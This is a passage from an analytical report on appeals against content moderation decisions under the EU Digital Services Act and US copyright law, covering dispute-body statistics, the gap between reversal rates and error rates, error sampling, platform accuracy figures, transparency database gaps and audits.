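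The wording doesn't specify how much a person has to do. A platform could have an employee read each complaint, or have one approve one of the software's proposed answers every few seconds, as Cigna's doctors did with insurance claims. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would take over more moderation decisions, but that people would keep a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Ströbele Romero asked whether Meta guarantees human oversight of appeals, and the company didn't answer.

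The number of complaints makes the cheaper reading attractive. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that, by the European Commission's February totals, users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. Over two years, users filed an average of about 226,000 complaints a day. At ten minutes per complaint and six productive hours per shift, answering them would take about 6,300 reviewers a day across all platforms. Together, the companies could afford that, but it is over a hundred times the staff needed for the whole Indian queue of official notices.

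*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains that these rights apply only to a fixed list of decisions. Husovec agrees to a limited extent with critics who would match the procedure to the harm, with an elaborate process for closing an account and a lighter one for labelling a sensitive post. When thousands of complaints are waiting, this would at least give the longest reviews to the people who stand to lose the most.

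### The European Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain an appeal or provide evidence. Someone whose page Meta had closed could not, for instance, attach a document proving they owned it. Without such evidence, the second reviewer has little more information than the first.

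Meta has promised to give users a text box for their explanation and let them attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). It will also cut the clicks needed to reach the form for reporting illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. The Commission made the promises binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, so users will get the text box almost three years after the case began.

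The settlement sets no time limit for answering an appeal. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases in Europe this year, wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. She also wants Meta to explain who will examine new evidence and how much of that work software will do. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that accepting Meta's promises doesn't mean Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). The Commission has no other open case on Meta's complaint procedures.

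Easier reporting could also add to the problem. If letting people report in two clicks leads to many more reports, Meta will make more removal decisions and probably more mistakes. The same staff may then have to handle the extra appeals.

### What the out-of-court bodies decide

A user who disagrees with the platform can choose any certified out-of-court body that covers the dispute. The body must normally decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or 180 if the case is highly complex. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

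Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 of them fell within its scope and contained enough information. The centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute.

| Type of decision | Number | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Default decisions, where the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 100% |
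| Decisions after reviewing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Reviewed cases about removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reviewed cases about posts left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Reviewed cases about suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 88% is nearly useless as a measure of platforms' accuracy, because most of it comes from default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed post within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. Such decisions appear to have grown from about half of the total in the centre's first report, judging by proportions reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, to 72% in the second. Much of the increase probably comes from disputes over account suspensions, which the centre began to accept in June 2025. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.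 Platforms sometimes say they can't find it.

A user can win by default and still not get their account back. The centre receives no consistent information on whether platforms follow its decisions, and every week it hears from users who feel the process has failed them. Platforms do act on some decisions. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred to meet Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March.

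User Rights, a body in Berlin, keeps better records of what happens afterwards. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. That figure includes many cases with missing information. The share was 72.1% in cases where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review. TikTok's handling of the content ended up matching the body's conclusion in nearly 90% of cases, compared with only about 13% for Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have reason to emphasise the value of outside review, although the low figure for Meta does not make the system look effective.

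User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case and invites it to reconsider. Platforms conceded before any ruling in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, including more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A platform that concedes after reading the explanation could often have done so weeks earlier if its own appeal form had asked for one. But some of these users may not have complained to the platform first, because the act lets them go straight to an outside body.

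Platforms also object to how the system is funded. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), writing in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* from the perspective of an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms, object that all eleven certified bodies are free to users while platforms pay even when they win, which rewards bodies for handling more disputes. The idea for the system came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Users in that experiment paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won, and the rulings were binding.

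The objection is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that charging users would fix the present system. A fee would discourage hopeless disputes, but it would also discourage people who doubt that Meta will obey a ruling in their favour. Hungary's regulator abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026, citing access. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November, lists five problem areas: fees, disagreements over which decisions qualify, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' rulings.

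A user can also go to court at any stage, though few people will hire a lawyer over one deleted post. A court can bind the platform, and in some countries a judge can issue an urgent interim order within days.

### Copyright counter-notices in the United States

American copyright law lets people contest a removal without requiring the hosting service to decide who is right. When the service removes a post after a copyright notice, it must promptly tell the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice that identifies the post and states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice must also include the person's name, address and telephone number, and their consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.

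The service forwards the counter-notice to the person who complained. It must restore the post between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless that person tells it that they have sued to stop the alleged infringement. Somebody who sent a false notice under an invented name is unlikely to sue, so the post will probably be restored.

Two or three weeks is still long enough for most abuse to succeed. Channel 781 lost its videos of government meetings days before a local election, so even an immediate counter-notice would probably have restored them only after the vote. The contractor in the Dog Book case allegedly needed the bookseller's pages offline for only 30 hours. The procedure also requires critics to give their home address to the person they criticised. It covers hosted material but not search results, so Press Gazette had no legal right to use it when Google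 delisted its article.

A service that ignores a counter-notice keeps its safe harbour against the copyright owner. It loses only its protection from claims by its own user, who usually has a weak case under the terms of service.

Even so, users have more recourse here than under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no counter-notice procedure. In India, many users can't use the complaints procedure effectively because the notice doesn't identify the order or authority that caused the removal.

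### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, and 10,000 of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 5% of the wrong removals and 1% of the other 90,000, which makes 500 and 900 appeals. If reviewers judge all 1,400 appeals perfectly, they overturn 500, so the reversal rate is about 36%, while the true error rate is 10%. The other 9,500 lawful posts stay offline.

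Let *e* be the error rate, *a* the share of wrongly affected people who appeal and *c* the share of everyone else who does. With perfect review,

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*c*).

The two rates are equal only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
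| The example above | 1,400 | 500 | 36% | 10% |
| Half as many wrong removals | 1,200 | 250 | 21% | 5% |
| 1% of both groups appeal | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Appeals are easier, so 10% and 4% appeal | 4,600 | 1,000 | 22% | 10% |
| Reviewers recognise only one mistake in five | 1,400 | 100 | 7% | 10% |

The last two rows matter most to a regulator. Making appeals easier cuts the reversal rate from 36% to 22%, even though the platform corrects twice as many mistakes. Careless review cuts it further, to 7%. So if Meta's reversal rate falls after it adds the text box, that alone won't show that its moderation has improved.

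The same uncertainty applies to the 30% of complaints that platforms in the EU upheld. If the platforms judged every complaint correctly, and people with a good case were five times as likely to complain as others, the error rate would be about 8%. If both groups were equally likely to complain, it would be 30%. The rate could be higher if reviewers rejected many good complaints.

The out-of-court figures are even harder to generalise from, because those users were persistent enough to find the body and fill in its form. The body could also review only the posts that platforms sent it, and a platform might send the cases it expects to win, or just those it can find.

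### When a correction comes too late

News loses its audience fastest. A post that would get half of its remaining views each day loses half of its audience if a platform takes it down at once and restores it a day later. It loses 88% if the platform restores it after three days and more than 99% after a week, but the platform may count the appeal as successful in all three cases.

An appeal over election posts must be decided before the vote if it is to restore them in time. In October 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. Meta apologised. A European group that took a similar suspension to Appeals Centre Europe that week could expect a decision around Christmas, based on the centre's average decision time.

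A late refund did little to help the Bank of America customers who faced eviction, and a business can suffer further harm while its appeal is pending. When Instagram disabled the page of PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, some festivals stopped answering PRAZZLE's messages. The founder paid for a subscription that promised access to human support and reached a person once, but still lost the account permanently.

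The Czech photograph, by contrast, was probably worth almost as much to the photographer in March as in December. A single time limit for all appeals would be too long for a campaign and shorter than necessary for a portfolio.

### Remedies for delay

Platforms could also automatically restore posts when nobody reviews the appeal in time, as suggested above for removals that no reviewer has confirmed. If reviewers finish 1,000 of the 1,400 appeals within a 48-hour limit and the other 400 are typical, this restores about 143 lawful posts and 257 unlawful ones. That may be tolerable for disputed insults but not for intimate images or instructions for an attack. Spammers would also learn to appeal everything, although the Digital Services Act lets platforms, after a warning, stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones.

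A platform can't safely adopt this rule alone when a statute or an official order required the removal. American law protects a service from copyright claims when it restores a post under the counter-notice procedure. Other laws would need to provide similar protection, or the platform would risk a penalty for each of the 257 posts.

Hiding a post is better than deleting it because its comments, links and followers are still there when the platform restores it. During an appeal over an account, the platform could block new posts and leave the old ones visible, which would have kept the PRAZZLE artists' work online.

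For elections and breaking news, where hiding helps little, a priority queue is the most practical remedy. Suppose a team closes 200 appeals a day and has 1,400 waiting, a week's work. If 140 of them concern an event in the next few days, taking those first answers them all within a day and delays the others by at most about 17 hours. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that report illegal content, but it doesn't require them to prioritise any appeals. The platform should choose urgent cases by the date of the event, because choosing them by the prominence of the account would mainly help politicians.

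Compensation works better for lost income than for lost votes. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the act. But a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach, so a platform that gave proper reasons and considered the complaint diligently may owe nothing. A fixed payment for each successful appeal would not depend on proving a breach, and it would give the firm a financial reason to take more care before removing anything.

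Paying for successful appeals would raise the removal threshold only modestly if few people appeal. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to lose $531 on average by missing an unlawful post, and $50 by removing a lawful one, would remove any post with more than about a 9% chance of being unlawful. If the firm had to pay $1,000 per successful appeal and 5% of those affected appealed, the average cost of a wrongful removal would rise by $50 and the threshold would rise to about 16%. If 20% appealed, the threshold would rise to about 32%.

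## Recording decisions, measuring errors and assigning responsibility

If the firm had to compensate users who win appeals, it would pay for every mistake, even though others may have contributed. An official may have issued a bad order, a complainant may have lied, a supplier may have sold the firm a poor classifier, or a reviewer may have approved the classifier's answer within seconds. Each can blame another, as when Indian officials blamed Meta's software and Meta cited Indian law.

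### Who answers for a wrongful action

An authority is responsible for its order, but usually the only consequence is that it has to withdraw it. Winning damages from a state is much harder. The people whom Michigan falsely accused of fraud spent about seven years in court before they learned that they could seek damages. In India, the police can also argue that the platform chose to remove the post, because it could have refused their notice.

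American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly false complaints but not for honest mistakes, and the removal section of the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't make them liable for either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. Auditors gave a quarter of the platforms they assessed a negative opinion on this duty, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms itself.

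The firm is responsible for breaches of its own duties. Users who claim compensation under Article 54 of the Digital Services Act must prove that the breach caused their loss, according to *The shares*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Reed Smith says that only people and companies that use the service can claim. Someone whose picture appears on a site they have never used might not qualify.

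American law often protects a firm that removes too much content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives limited protection, and Section 230 shields services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Platforms' contract terms also usually let them delete posts largely as they choose. An American whose lawful post is removed may therefore have no claim against anyone.

The supplier of a classifier usually has no contract with the person affected, and its contract with the firm commonly caps its liability at about a year's fees. If a platform pays $200,000 a year for a classifier and a faulty update leads to $5 million in penalties, it may recover only 4% of the loss. Under data protection law, however, the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling could make the supplier of a score responsible for the decision. The AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to state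 the systems' accuracy in the instructions, which would give buyers a figure to hold them to, but most moderation tools don't count as high-risk.

Reviewers rarely pay damages, because employers are normally liable to outsiders for mistakes staff make at work. Reviewers can still lose their jobs over a proposal they had no time to check.

The law makes a firm responsible for leaving an unlawful post online or wrongly refusing a refund, whatever tool it uses. Critics who conclude that responsibility disappears among all these parties are therefore mostly wrong about such cases. Regulators fined Bank of America, not the designers of its filter. A law that demands only reasonable efforts may excuse an error that careful testing would have missed, but the firm would then have to show how it tested.

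The critics are more nearly right about lawful posts, but automation isn't the main reason, because the protection for good-faith removal also applies when an employee deletes a post by hand. Automation does make it harder for users to find out whether the order, the match or the reviewer was wrong, and therefore whom to challenge. Users need the firm's records to find this out.

### What a decision record must hold

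The table gives an invented record for the earlier Indian example, in which an order against a doctored picture of a politician also led software to restrict the original photograph.

| Field | Entry | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Police notice 4471, naming a different post | Whether an authority named this post |
| Times | Notice received 14:02, match found 14:20, post restricted 14:21 | Whether the firm met the deadline |
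| Software and rule versions | Image matcher 3.2, limit of 31 bits, IT Rules of February 2026 | Which other posts the same settings affected |
| Score | 24 bits differ | How close the case was to the threshold |
| Reviewer and time spent | Reviewer 118, 9 seconds | Whether anyone had time to compare the pictures |
| Reason | "Identical copy of the post in notice 4471" | Whether the facts support the stated ground |
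| Appeal | Filed after two days, upheld after six | Whether the firm also restored the other matches |

The score contradicts the reason, because two pictures that differ by 24 bits are not identical. Without the score, the record would show no sign of the error. The firm also has to keep both pictures so that someone can compare them. If it used a language model, it needs to store the full prompt and answer, since the supplier may change or withdraw the model before anyone appeals. The review software should record the time spent, because a reviewer with a quota has a reason to misstate it.

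In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a general test for such records. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, tell how far it applies, challenge it, and either repeat it or see why that is impossible. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, including what the decision does not establish. For instance, the restriction in the table doesn't establish that the photograph is illegal outside India.

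Software can check that every field has an entry, but not that the entries are true. Brandes altered a sample record to make a split vote look unanimous, and the record passed every automatic check. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, in one account in bulk before an audit. An auditor should therefore compare a firm's records with logs the firm doesn't control, such as a government portal's record of when it sent a notice.

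### Estimating how often removals are wrong

Even truthful records don't show how many decisions were wrong, and a reversal rate covers only decisions that people appealed. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* (Davy) argues that counts of removals and appeals can never measure accuracy without human judgments of the content. A firm can get those judgments by having lawyers assess a random sample of past removals, with no deadline and without seeing the software's answer.

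If the firm expects an error rate *e* and wants to know it to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*²

cases. For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, that is 1,825. At ten minutes each, they take about 304 hours, so one person could assess them in a quarter. The number is nearly the same whether the firm made 100,000 removals or 5 million. A small firm gains less from sampling. If it made only 2,000 removals, it would still have to check about 950.

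A small sample can contain no errors even when many decisions are wrong. If 1% of removals were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. So finding no errors in 300 cases doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 54,000 mistakes among Meta's 5.44 million restrictions in India.

An average error rate can also hide poor performance in a particular language. Suppose 95% of removals are in widely used languages and 4% of those are wrong, while 24% of the removals in ten smaller languages are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. A sample of 1,825 removals would include only about nine from each smaller language, too few to identify which has the highest error rate.

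The firm has to sample each language and legal ground separately. With 24 languages and five grounds, there are 120 groups, and sampling 1,825 cases from each would make 219,000. If the firm accepts a margin of error of three percentage points, it needs only 203 cases per group, or 24,360 in total, which take about 4,060 hours to review. It calculates the overall error rate by weighting each group by its share of all removals.

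An average error rate can hide a high error rate for one language. York and McSherry (2026) report in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to leaked documents. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, not that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

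The lawyers make mistakes too, and a larger sample doesn't correct for them. If they recognise 90% of wrongful removals but also judge 3% of correct removals to be wrongful, they will measure a true error rate of 5% as 7.4%. Having two lawyers judge each case independently shows how often they disagree. Facebook objected in 2019 that ambiguous cases would complicate published figures on precision and recall, although Davy notes that it already used such figures internally. It could have reported the disputed cases as a separate category.

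### Sampling what the software left alone

A firm has to check the complaints it rejected and the posts its software left up, as well as its removals. If it sampled only removals, it could improve its measured results by removing almost nothing. Rejected complaints are easy to sample because many concern borderline posts. But unlawful posts are so rare among ordinary uploads that a random sample of 1,825 might contain only one or two.

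The firm can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the posts that scored just below the threshold. The figures here are invented.

| Group | Posts | Checked | Unlawful among those checked | Estimated unlawful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Left up, score just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Left up, low score | 9,950,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 1,990 |

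The software removed about 9,000 of 13,990 unlawful posts, a recall of 64%. But the estimate for the last group depends on only two posts. That group could plausibly contain from about 240 to 7,200 unlawful posts, so recall could be between 47% and 74%. The firm should publish that range along with the 64%.

### The accuracy figures platforms publish

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language. A common template, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025, also includes precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results from eight large platforms.

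If a platform measured accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* on the same set of items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be

(1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
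| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The platforms evidently measured very different things. Facebook could miss nearly half of the items that broke its rules and still report 100% accuracy, because such items were so rare in the set it examined. TikTok's figures imply a set in which almost everything broke the rules, so they are of little use for judging how its software treats acceptable posts. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of items, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89.6%. The figures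 may be averages across different systems or countries. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its software found fewer than two in every 1,000 items that broke its rules, so the company probably defined recall in an unusual way.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the platforms. They also mostly concern the platforms' own rules, so they don't measure how well the software applies a statute.

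The figures by language are even less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. If so, it can't compare its software's error rates between languages such as Maltese and German.

### Missing and inconsistent entries in the EU database

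Platforms must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction "without undue delay", and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by mid-November 2026, according to Brandes. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed the 353 million statements that eight platforms submitted in the first 100 days and found that a significant fraction were inconsistent.

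Trujillo and colleagues examined another 630 million records from the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' own reports. Both sources should show the same number of actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its terms of service.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
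| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X reported 388,095 actions that followed notices of illegal content, but none appeared in the database under that heading. It submitted almost nothing during the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days. A regulator tracking removals during an election would have received much of X's data after the vote.

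The database also doesn't reliably show how often people take part in decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked almost all its entries as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider that implausible because X supposedly made those decisions on the day the content appeared.

Even an entry that reaches the database may contain little explanation. Brandes used a language model to grade 25 entries from 25 platforms and checked the grades. Eighteen entries contained no explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another stated that it had copied a date from a different field just to upload the entry. No entry included instructions for challenging the decision, but the public format has no field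 for them, and the notice sent to the user may have included them. The sample is too small to show how common these faults are.

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose comparing the database with platforms' reports, as Trujillo and colleagues later did, and with the platforms' underlying data. Regulators and approved researchers can request that data under the Digital Services Act. The second comparison is more valuable because a platform could give the same false figure in its report and the database.

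### Audits that platforms commission

Every year, the largest platforms must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the act. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviews the first 19 audits. Auditors found that 12 services met the basic duty to report on moderation, three met it partly and three failed. X, for example, had left out the error rates of its automated systems. At the online fashion shop Zalando, the auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. LinkedIn's auditor could reach no conclusion because the company lacked documentation of the systems behind its report.

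Few auditors compared the reports with the database. X's auditor found that the platform had met its duty to submit statements, although Tessa and colleagues reported more inconsistencies for X than for any other platform. Auditors also tested samples of moderation decisions to see whether staff had followed the required procedures. These tests don't establish whether the removed posts were unlawful.

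Platforms choose and pay their auditors. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting was unusually critical of X in the first round of audits, and that X then hired another firm, BDO. FTI's audit found X non-compliant with nine requirements. BDO's contained no negative opinion on any individual duty, according to KPMG, though it was negative overall because of the European Commission's investigations. X may have fixed some problems, since Trujillo and colleagues rate its latest report among the best of the eight, but its database entries the worst.

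Wikipedia, by contrast, went from being the only service with no negative opinions in the first round to having the highest share of them in the second. Changes at Wikipedia alone are unlikely to explain this, so comparing one year's audit with the next is risky.

Across all services, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%. Auditors still found reports without accuracy or error rates, as well as duplicate and missing database entries.

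### The EFF's proposals and the cost of disclosure

York and McSherry make eight recommendations. Companies should use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, disclose when and how they use it, and regularly audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data. Companies should also have people decide appeals, publish the results of human rights assessments and audit their suppliers. Lawmakers should avoid requiring automated moderation, which India mandates for copies, and should not dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

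The proposal on suppliers is particularly useful because a firm that pays the penalty and can recover only a year's fees from its supplier has a strong reason to test a classifier before buying it. But the EFF sets no sample size for audits and doesn't ask companies to publish error rates, so a company could check 300 cases privately and claim to follow the advice.

Firms and their advisers object to the cost of disclosure. Prighter, which sells compliance services, calls the EU's reporting template overly complicated for the average service, which has little or nothing to report. The objection is fair for small firms but not for large ones. At $60 an hour, having lawyers check the 24,360 cases in the sampling example would cost about $244,000, less than the total of five maximum penalties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

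Firms may worry more about the legal risk. If a platform documents a 5% error rate, its users can use that figure as evidence in a lawsuit, while a competitor that never measured its errors has no such record to disclose. Requiring every large platform to measure its errors would remove that disadvantage. Firms can also reasonably argue that publishing exact thresholds would help people evade detection, but they can still publish error rates and give the thresholds to the regulator in confidence.
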